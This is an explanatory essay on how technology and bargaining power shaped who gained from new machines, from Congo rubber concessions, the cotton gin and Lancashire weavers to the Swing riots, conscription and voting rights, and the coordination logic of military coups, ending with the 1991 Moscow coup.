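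The advantage also depended on the other side lacking the same weapons. Two years earlier, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II, who had bought modern rifles from European dealers, had destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. Ethiopia kept its independence for another forty years.

The telegraph mattered more for holding an empire than for conquering it. In the 1830s, a letter from Britain took five to eight months to reach India, and the writer might wait two years for a reply. By the 1870s, a telegram could get there in about five hours. A government in London could now direct its officials abroad, whereas men like Clive had made decisions themselves and explained them afterwards.

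### Control of the cables

The same cables gave Britain power over other governments. British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea cables at the end of the nineteenth century, and foreign governments, banks and newspapers used them because of their global reach. Reddy notes in a short essay that cables were expensive and became more useful as more places joined. A rival also needed landing sites, relay stations and repair ships, and Britain had most of these. Britain could favour some users and hinder others through routes, prices and censorship, without a treaty or military force.

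For decades the telegraph gave most users only a faster way to communicate. When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and Germany had to send messages by radio or over lines that Britain could monitor. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He sent the offer over an American diplomatic line that passed through London, where British codebreakers intercepted it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

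Reddy thinks Britain kept this advantage only while the alternatives were worse, and lost it as radio spread and other countries built their own routes.

### One man's colony

King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, although his government showed little interest in one. According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, he persuaded other European powers that he had charitable aims in central Africa, including an end to the slave trade. Britain, France and Germany gave way partly to avoid conflict with one another over the region. In 1885 the Congo Free State became his personal property. He never went there, and he ruled it by decree, without the parliament he had to work with in Belgium.

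Leopold's Congo colony was expensive until the pneumatic tyre created demand for rubber in the 1890s. By then Leopold had declared all land and raw materials state property, and he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in large parts of the north. He was the majority shareholder in both.

One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. The rubber came from wild vines, and as these ran out, men in one area spent ten days of every fourteen in the forest. Each post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. The sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and held their families for ransom. The companies made sentries bring back a human hand for every bullet they used,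 as proof that they had not wasted it.

So Leopold needed thousands of armed Africans, but this did not protect the villagers. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because strangers were more willing to use violence. They also broke the authority of anyone who might have organized a refusal. In July 1902, they had 44 village chiefs from the area around a single post in prison. An estimated 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920, many from hunger and disease. The figure is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

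Opposition grew abroad. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. The British consul Roger Casement collected testimony from survivors, and in 1904 the two men helped found the Congo Reform Association, which held public meetings and showed missionaries' photographs of mutilated people. A commission of inquiry that Leopold himself appointed confirmed many of the charges. In 1908 Belgium took the colony from him, though it paid him 50 million francs.

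The campaign was probably the main reason Leopold's personal rule ended. It also helped end the rubber terror, which stopped partly because the vines in the north were nearly exhausted by 1905 and the two companies left the following year. Belgian officials went on using forced labour.

### What the rubber companies left behind

Lowes and Montero tested whether the concessions still affect people's lives by comparing villages just inside their borders with villages just outside. A comparison with the rest of the Congo would have proved little, because companies usually choose places for a reason. Leopold's officials had drawn these borders around river basins in country that Europeans had barely explored, so villages on either side should have been similar. Lowes and Montero found no clear differences in rainfall, soil, disease or earlier population. Any gap that now appears at the border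 is therefore probably due to the concessions.

The companies lasted only 14 years, but a century later, household surveys from 2007 and 2014 found that people inside the old borders had less education, less wealth and worse health than people outside. To find out why, the two economists interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near one of the borders, and compared those whose families came from inside with those whose families came from outside. Village chiefs inside were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs outside. They also did less to maintain roads and schools and to settle disputes.

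People from the concession areas were more trusting, though, and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because their chiefs did so little for them, and that this lets bad chiefs stay in office. That explanation is less certain than the gap itself because it rests on interviews in one town. The children of migrants to Gemena do about equally well wherever their families came from, which suggests that the harm lies in the villages and their institutions.

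Before the rubber concessions, nearly all the local headmen on both sides of what became the concession border had already inherited their position, according to the records that Lowes and Montero use. It seems that many villages outside the concessions later began to elect their chiefs, while those inside more often kept the ruling families that the rubber companies and colonial officials had favoured.

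## The cotton gin and the factory: who gained from new machines

The pneumatic tyre made forced labour in the Congo profitable, although nobody designed it for that purpose. A century earlier, the cotton gin had a similar effect on slavery in the American South.

In the early 1790s, planters in the American South could grow far more cotton than they could clean. Long-staple cotton has smooth seeds that come out easily, but it grew well only near the coast. Inland farms could grow short-staple cotton, whose sticky seeds cling to the fibre. According to EBSCO's *Cotton gin and US patent legislation*, separating the two took so long that the crop wasn't profitable. A person working by hand could clean only about a pound of fibre a day.

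In 1793 Eli Whitney, a recent Yale graduate who had gone to Georgia to work as a tutor, built a machine to separate cotton fibre from its seeds. A crank turned a cylinder covered with wire teeth, which pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds, and rotating brushes then swept it off the teeth. One of these gins (short for "engines") could clean up to 50 pounds of cotton a day, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*.

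The gin saved labour in cleaning cotton, but it made each additional enslaved field worker more valuable to their owner. Cleaning had limited how much cotton planters grew. Suppose one worker spends 300 days growing and picking 300 pounds of cotton, which then takes another 300 days to clean by hand. With a gin, the cleaning takes six days. Each pound now requires about half as much labour, so planters want to grow much more cotton. They have no machine for hoeing or picking, so they need more workers in the fields.

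British mills bought most of the new cotton. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) cites figures for the American crop in 1791 and 1821. The table lists them with the 1860 crop and the census counts of enslaved people.

| | Cotton crop (pounds) | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–91 | 2 million | 0.7 million |
| 1820–21 | 182 million | 1.5 million |
| 1860 | about 2 billion | 4.0 million |

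The gin didn't cause all of the increase in the last column. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, so most of the growth came from births, and the number would probably have risen considerably without the gin. Cotton had more effect on where enslaved people lived and on how much slaveholders stood to lose from abolition. Slaveholders sold or marched about a million people from older states such as Virginia to new cotton land further south and west. ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, counts six slave states in 1790 and 15 in 1860. By the mid-1800s, the South supplied three fifths of American exports, most of them cotton. Plantations also grew larger, and DocsTeach's *Eli Whitney's Cotton Gin Patent Drawing* describes the work on them as more regimented and relentless.

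The amount of cotton one person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, and the gain went to the planters. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the increase to whipping and rising quotas, while the economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute most of it to new varieties that were easier to pick.

Planters needed more enslaved field workers every year, but this gave the workers little power over them. State laws let owners whip or sell anyone who refused to work, and patrols of white men, many of whom owned no slaves, hunted those who fled. This challenges the idea that people are protected when their rulers depend on their cooperation. Such dependence may protect people only where they can refuse together and survive.

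The cotton gin did not require slavery. By about 1880 the South was growing more cotton than before the Civil War, with workers who were legally free. But many were sharecroppers in debt to the people who still owned the land.

### Spinners and weavers

Much of the cotton went to Lancashire, in the north of England. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300. The first of the new machines, the spinning jenny, was small enough for a cottage, but later ones needed a mill and a rich owner. Cotton spinners complained about this to Parliament in 1780, saying that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the newer patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich.

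People who had spun by hand lost their work, but the cheap yarn created more work for weavers, nearly all of whom still worked at home on handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

By 1806 a weaver's weekly wage had fallen to 20 shillings, and by 1820 it was just over 8, less than the 10 or so that a factory worker made. After adjusting for prices, weavers' pay more than halved in those fourteen years. Near the town of Colne, a family of six had about 47 shillings a week left after paying for its looms in 1814, and less than 8 in 1833.

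Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay. By the mid-1820s, it let one boy produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. But the power loom can't explain the early part of the fall, which began around 1800, because Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, alongside 212,000 handloom weavers. A likelier cause is that too many people had entered the trade, since the number of handloom weavers rose by another 30% between 1806 and 1820, while war with France disrupted exports. The power loom mattered much more after 1820. Britain had 100,000 of them by 1833, and by 1862 only about 3,000 handloom weavers remained.

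Factory workers also had less power to refuse an employer's terms than weavers who worked at home. A home weaver chose when to work and could usually find another merchant to deal with. A factory owner controlled the machines, set the hours, and preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to discipline. Until 1824 the law forbade workers to band together to raise their pay, but nobody enforced it against factory owners, who agreed among themselves not to hire people who had quit another mill nearby. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that weavers lost standing when they went into a mill, because even a poor weaver had been his own master and in the mill he was only a "hand". This may be one reason so many weavers stayed at their looms when factories paid more, although the factories didn't have nearly enough jobs for them.

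### The Luddites

In March 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing their employers' knitting frames and signing threats as Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. Over the next two years, cloth finishers in Yorkshire attacked shearing machines and weavers in Lancashire attacked power looms.

The knitting frame was more than two hundred years old when the Luddites attacked it, although they now have a reputation for hating new technology. The knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot", because workers who could not legally form a union could still make it expensive for employers to ignore them. Some Nottinghamshire employers did raise pay for a while.

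The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Machine-breaking continued here and there until about 1816, but it did not stop manufacturers from using the machines.

### Output and wages

The weavers were only one trade, and other people might have gained what they lost. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living, across Britain as a whole. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book accused English industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery.

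Allen thinks the pause was part of how industrial growth worked. New machines raised the rate of return on capital from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners of capital, who did most of the saving, put these profits into more mills and machines. For decades there was too little capital to equip every worker, and wages stayed flat while profits rose. By about mid-century, investment had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

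Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He recalculated the 46% from Allen's own sources and got 39%. He also found that Allen's preferred price index gives an 18% rise in wages rather than 12%. These two figures narrow the gap but still leave a large one.

He also objects that the gap doesn't show that employers took a larger share. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 shirts a week, which sell for 2 shillings each, and earns 10 shillings, or half of what the shirts bring in. New machines let the worker make 20 shirts, but competition pushes the price down to 1 shilling. The shirts still bring in 20 shillings, and the worker still earns half. His output has doubled, but if bread costs the same as before, his standard of living has hardly changed, even though the mill owner's share is no bigger. The people who buy shirts have gained, and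 in Britain's case many of them lived abroad.

Labour's share of national income is therefore

(*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*)

where *w* is the money wage, *Y*/*L* is output per worker and *p* is the price of what workers produce, rather than of what they buy. Allen lacked good data on *p* and used the cost of living instead. With newer data, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas on Allen's figures it fell to 44%. The share of profits did rise, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents.

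Economists also disagree about how much real wages rose. Crafts lists two other estimates for 1780 to 1840, 35% and 46.5%. The higher one is Gregory Clark's, and much of his disagreement with Allen is about the price of bread. Clark worked it out from the price of wheat, while Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf. Allen's method looks better. But even a small rise was a good result by the standard of earlier centuries. Britain's population was growing unusually fast, and Crafts calculates that such growth would previously have cut real wages by about a quarter.

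The weavers' losses appear with either price index. The safest conclusion is that the average worker's living standards rose slowly for two generations and lagged behind output. It is much less certain that capitalists took the difference from labour.

### Machines that replace and machines that help

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attack the assumption that higher productivity sooner or later raises everyone's wages, which they call the productivity bandwagon. In a later paper, they describe how the economist David Ricardo came to doubt it. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He then sat on a committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. In August 1819 soldiers broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people calling for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo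 Massacre. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though no document proves it.

The argument depends on the difference between what workers produce on average and what one more worker would add. For example, ten people each weave 10 yards of cloth by hand, 100 yards in all. The owner then buys a machine that makes 150 yards with two people to tend it. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 75, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay more. Railways, by contrast, gave people new tasks. They needed drivers, clerks and repairmen, and each extra worker let the company run more trains. Acemoglu and Johnson think such new tasks were rare before the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850.

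Even when workers are useful, employers may not pay them more unless the workers can insist on it. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in later growth because they gained the vote and could form unions. They also say that employers and inventors could have made different choices about technology, and that firms can likewise choose whether to use AI to replace and monitor workers or to make them more capable.

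Allen's account is a problem for the political part of this argument, because in his model wages recover through investment alone. The timing also supports his account, since real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or later and unions had no secure legal standing until 1871. So organised pressure probably didn't start the rise, although it may have helped sustain it.

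Machines are also hard to sort into the two kinds in advance. Spinning machines replaced spinners but, for twenty years, made weavers better off than ever. The mill owners who supposedly chose to replace workers were competing with one another, so an owner who refused might have gone bankrupt.

But Parliament could set rules for all the mills at once. In 1833 it banned textile mills from employing children under nine, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. The mills kept their power looms and went on growing. Parliament could change the terms on which people worked with the machines, even if it could not have stopped the machines from spreading.

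### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers in southern England had a simpler grievance. In winter, many of them lived by threshing, or beating harvested grain with a flail to separate it from the husks. This work could provide half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered machine let one do the work of ten.

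In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot. Over the following months, crowds across England burned haystacks, broke machines and demanded money, while farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". There were about 3,000 incidents, and people attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army restored order, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which they later commuted.

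Historians had also blamed bad harvests, poor relief and the enclosure of common land for the riots. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They identified threshing machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farming surveys, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine, compared with 13.6% of those where they found none.

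Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced whether farmers bought machines but had no other connection with unrest, and they chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with only heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay. Riots had been about equally common in the two kinds of parish before 1830, but in 1830 the parishes with lighter soils had many more. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil predicts, Caprettini and Voth estimated that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

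Taken literally, that number is probably too high, because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of these. If about one machine in nine was advertised, the estimate comes to less than one riot per actual machine, but the evidence that machines caused riots is still strong.

Machines also led to more riots where labourers had fewer alternatives. In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive.

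### Why the rich might share the vote

None of the rioting labourers could vote. At most 3% of the English population could, and local landowners in practice controlled many seats in Parliament. In 1832 the Great Reform Act gave seats to the growing industrial cities and votes to many middle-class men. In 2000 and 2001, Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson published a theory of why an elite would give up power like this.

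They assume that the poor can seldom organise a revolt and that the rich know it. When a revolt threatens, the rich can promise higher wages or more relief, but they have no reason to keep the promise once the crowd goes home. Suppose a revolution would be worth £10 to each poor family every year afterwards, and the rich are willing to pay each family £30 in any year when a revolution is possible. If that is every second year, families can expect £15 a year on average and have no reason to revolt. If it is only one year in ten, they can expect £3 a year, and they do better to revolt while they have the chance. To stop them, the rich have to offer something that is hard to take back later, such as the vote. Oddly, the rich may therefore have to grant democracy only when the threat of revolt is rare, because payments are enough to prevent a revolt when the threat is constant.

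Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested part of this theory with the Swing riots. Most of the riots happened between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on reform, because the government's reform bill had passed the House of Commons by only 302 votes to 301. The Whigs supported the bill and most Tories opposed it. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared them with the change in support for the Whigs.

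The Whigs' average share of the seats rose from 43% to 57%. By the simplest estimate, each nearby riot raised that share by about half a percentage point, so the average constituency's nine or ten riots account for roughly a third of the rise. When Aidt and Franck compared constituencies that had seen more than one riot with similar ones that hadn't, the riots accounted for about three quarters of the rise. Riots more than 50 km away made no clear difference. The places that later had riots did not already favour the Whigs in 1830, which suggests that the riots themselves changed voters' minds.

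A third method gave the largest effect, about 2.5 points per riot. It relies on the riots having spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, in Kent, so that places a few days' walk away had more of them than distant ones. But places farther from Kent are also farther from the south-east as a whole. When the two economists allowed for each constituency's latitude and longitude, the estimate lost most of its precision, so the smaller estimates seem safer.

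The election was also only one of several obstacles. The House of Lords rejected the bill later in 1831 and passed it in 1832 only after more unrest, this time in the cities, and a promise from the king to create new lords if necessary. The Whig leaders had wanted reform before the machine-breaking began. Aidt and Franck believe that reform would have come without the riots, "but not in 1832". *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), a study of the 302–301 vote, found that peaceful campaigning mattered too, and that some members supported the bill because their own counties would gain seats.

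In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar effects elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But governments have also extended the vote for other reasons, such as rewarding soldiers.

The labourers got very little. The Act raised the share of English people who could vote to between 4 and 6%, but farm workers were not among them, and most had to wait until 1884 for the vote. Aidt and Franck think that the voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief much harsher, and a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle, in Dorset, to transportation to Australia after they formed a union.

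In Virginia, a revolt at about the same time brought no concession. In August 1831 Nat Turner led a rebellion of enslaved people who killed about 55 white people, and white militiamen crushed it within days. That winter the state legislature debated ending slavery gradually, but instead passed stricter laws on black preachers and meetings. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory allows for this, because an elite that can easily put down a revolt has no need to concede. Virginia's slaveholders also had far more to lose than English landowners did, and they could rely on their militia to fire on rebels.

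## Mass armies, the vote and soldiers who refuse

Virginia's slaveholders needed only a few thousand militiamen to put down Nat Turner's revolt, and those men had their own reasons to defend slavery. In the world wars, governments needed millions of soldiers, most of whom had much less to gain from the existing order. If rulers share power when they depend on people who could refuse to fight, we would expect them to have shared it then.

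### How armies grew to millions

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, the food supply limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but an army that stayed in one place soon ate everything the nearby farms had, and the horses that pulled its supply wagons needed feeding too. This is one reason Napoleon's armies moved so quickly.

Railways removed that limit. Trains could supply a huge army with food and ammunition, and the telegraph let generals command it from a distance. France first relied heavily on railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. Rifles also became cheap enough to arm everyone. France acquired about a million breech-loading rifles between 1866 and 1870, and a recruit could learn to fire one in a few weeks.

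Governments conscripted men because paying millions of volunteers a normal wage would have required enormous taxes. Conscription was older than the railways, but it had mostly fallen on the poor. Napoleon, for example, let a rich man pay someone else to serve in his place. An army of millions needed the middle classes as well, and people accept service more readily when they believe everyone has to serve. Austria made conscription universal in 1868, and France did so for good in 1905.

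In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives the averages for years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Soldiers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew about fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of people who served hardly changed. That share doubled in the twentieth century, mostly because of the world wars, when it reached 16% in one country.

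Many political scientists trace mass armies to the French Revolution, whose leaders called on the whole nation to fight in 1793. Onorato and colleagues found no significant change in army size after 1789, a large rise after 1859 and a fall after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. Many other things changed around those dates, so their analysis also included the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. Countries with more railways mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Once they allowed for both factors, the dates no longer made a significant difference.

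Governments might have built railways because they expected a war, so the three researchers predicted the size of each great power's network from those of neighbouring countries that were not great powers. The result held. The researchers accept that railways may still have worked partly by making people feel that they belonged to one nation. The evidence on the decline of mass armies is weaker, because nuclear weapons also made them less useful. But Soviet planners worried from the late 1970s that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to send a mass army west across Europe.

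### Votes for soldiers

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether conscription widened the vote. The study covered 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still could not vote, and 47 extensions of the vote to more classes of men. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in any year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% during a war.

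Ingesson and colleagues conclude that governments offered men the vote in exchange for risking their lives. Their evidence fits this explanation better than the possibility that governments feared a revolt by armed men coming home. That fear should also have led to wider democratic reform, especially just after wars, but they found no link between conscription and a change from dictatorship to democracy. They also found no link between conscription and votes for women, whom hardly any country conscripted.

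The 11.9% figure must be based on only a fraction of the 47 extensions, and some governments had other reasons to be alarmed, as mass war and revolution coincided around 1918. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen found that European countries were more likely to widen the vote when revolutions broke out in neighbouring countries.

The idea that states granted the vote in exchange for military service fits Britain quite well. Britain relied on volunteers until it introduced conscription in 1916, when roughly two fifths of men still had no vote. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Canada's government needed support for conscription in 1917, so it gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses, and to soldiers' female relatives. It also took the vote away from many immigrants born in enemy countries.

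In the new German Empire, Otto von Bismarck gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, after conscripts had won a war against France. But the emperor, not parliament, appointed and dismissed the chancellor. Russia conscripted about 15 million men in the First World War under a tsar who could dissolve parliament when he liked. In the Second World War the Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform. All adults could vote, but the ballot listed only one candidate. Soviet soldiers also had little chance to bargain, since military courts sentenced about 150,000 of them to death during the war.

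Mass war may therefore have helped people gain the vote, but governments could grant the vote without letting voters remove them from office. Where elections decided who governed, people kept the vote after the need for soldiers had passed. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and France phased it out by 2001, and neither country took away the vote.

### The conscription of wealth

Mass war had a clearer effect on taxes. Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation* reviews a book by Scheve and Stasavage and reports their figures for the First World War. In the countries that mobilised for the war, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In the others, it rose from 10% to 17%.

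Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, followed 20 countries over two centuries and estimated that mass mobilisation raised the top tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. They found no evidence that giving all men the vote raised it, though competitive elections may have increased the effect of war. In one of their two models, war raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by almost nothing elsewhere. In the other, war raised taxes in both groups, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

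They attribute the rise to ideas about fairness. People thought that if the state made poor men risk their lives, it should make the rich give up some of their money, and politicians in Britain and Canada spoke of the "conscription of wealth". Hemel suggests that the rise may instead reflect the poor's stronger bargaining position, because armies needed more young men than the rich could supply. He adds that neither explanation accounts for how long the high rates lasted. The top American tax rate stayed above 90% for a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% as the country was sending more troops to Vietnam.

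*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) offers some evidence for the fairness explanation. Tchaouchev mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War and compared constituencies in England and Wales. Left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote between 1918 and 1935 for each additional percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who had died. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for taxes on the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Towns that had lost more men did not have more soldiers to withhold in the 1920s than other towns did, so this looks more like a sense of injustice than bargaining. Tchaouchev does not rule out the government's war debts as a cause.

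Damage from the war may also have limited the new taxes. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports that taxes on the rich rose much less in countries that had to rebuild their capital. Scheve and Stasavage disagree, because France suffered heavy destruction and raised its rates about as much as Britain and the United States did.

### Why officers join the side they expect to win

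Soldiers can also help someone seize power. The American general George Marshall argued in 1945 that an army of citizens would protect a country against this, but Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscription had no fewer coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. But the revolt of French generals in Algeria in April 1961 failed largely because conscripts would not obey them.

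In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He counted any action by part of the army, police or security forces that aimed to overthrow the government, and called it a success if the government stayed out of power for at least a week. He found that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt in those years, as did 67% in Latin America and half in Asia (quoted in Anderson, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, 2016).

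Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a civil war, so they try to guess what other officers will do. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins.

The table gives made-up payoffs for one officer. He gets a small reward if he sides with the winners. If he backs a failed coup, he may face a firing squad, and if he defends a government that falls, he loses his career.

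| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins it | 2 | −10 |
| He stays loyal | −6 | 2 |

Joining makes him 8 points better off if the coup succeeds and 12 points worse off if it fails. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he should join when 8*p* is greater than 12(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.6.

Now suppose he loves the government, and its survival is worth 5 points to him. This adds 5 to both numbers in the right-hand column, because he gets those points whether or not he helped the government survive. The difference between joining and staying loyal hasn't changed, so he still joins if *p* is above 0.6, which is why an unpopular coup can succeed. This doesn't hold if the officer commands enough troops to decide the result himself, because his choice then changes *p*.

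*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a similar model to predict when a coup will succeed. Each officer has slightly different information about how strong the government is. An officer who is indifferent between joining and staying out can't tell whether the others are more or less hopeful than he is, so any turnout, from nobody to everybody, seems equally likely to him. If the coup needs a share θ of the officers, he puts its chance of success at 1 − θ. With the payoffs in the table, he joins if 1 − θ is above 0.6, so the coup succeeds if it needs fewer than 40% of the officers. This result assumes that everyone's information is very accurate. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have given such predictions only limited support.

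Plotters try to raise everyone's estimate of *p* by seizing the radio station and announcing that they have already won, even if few units have joined them. Senior officers can do this more convincingly, and Singh found that coups led from the top of the army succeeded more often than those led by junior officers. But in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) points out that generals may also succeed because they command more force. The overall success rate of coups is also hard to interpret. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that it stays near one half because plotters wait until the odds justify the risk.

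Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, thinks Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues the whole army was behind them. Once people learned that Hitler was alive, nobody believed this claim, because everyone assumed that ordinary soldiers would stay loyal to him. This seems to refine Singh's theory more than refute it, since beliefs about other people's loyalty are part of *p*. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder to reconcile with Singh's view that street protests rarely matter. The plotters took over a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

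### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally controlled nearly all the armed men in the country. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

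But the plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest of the Soviet republics. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside and called the takeover illegal. State television showed this on the evening news. At a press conference that day, viewers could see the hands of the plotters' nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, shaking. A few tank crews switched sides to guard the parliament.

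According to Orbach, Singh argues that the plotters were much stronger than Yeltsin's side but lost the contest over expectations. Yeltsin's supporters spread stories that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. Some soldiers had changed sides, but far fewer than the stories claimed. Because of these stories, the plotters themselves came to believe that their troops would probably not obey.

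The KGB's Alpha unit was supposed to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August, while tens of thousands of people stood around it. Its officers were unwilling, and army commanders warned that an attack would kill many civilians. They also had reason to fear being blamed, because politicians in Moscow had denied giving the orders after soldiers killed protesters in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991. Nobody began the attack, and later that morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

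Several officers later said that they had refused on principle. Some probably had, but once Yeltsin had won, officers had a reason to say so whatever their motive. A commander who only wanted to avoid being the only one to attack would have behaved the same way. The crowd mattered to both kinds of officer because it meant that nobody could take the building without a massacre.

### How many supporters a leader needs

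Officers are only some of the people a leader has to keep content. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors argue that the number of such people largely determines how a leader governs. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. In a two-party democracy, the selectorate is all the voters and the winning coalition is about half of them. Under a military junta, the winning coalition may be a dozen generals.

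Suppose the leader of a million people has $100 million a year to spend, either on cash for supporters or on clinics worth $500 a year to every resident. If the leader has 1,000 supporters, they will prefer the cash, which comes to $100,000 each, but 500,000 supporters would get only $200 each and will prefer the clinics. The preference changes at 200,000 supporters, where each share of the cash is $500, however kind or greedy the leader is.

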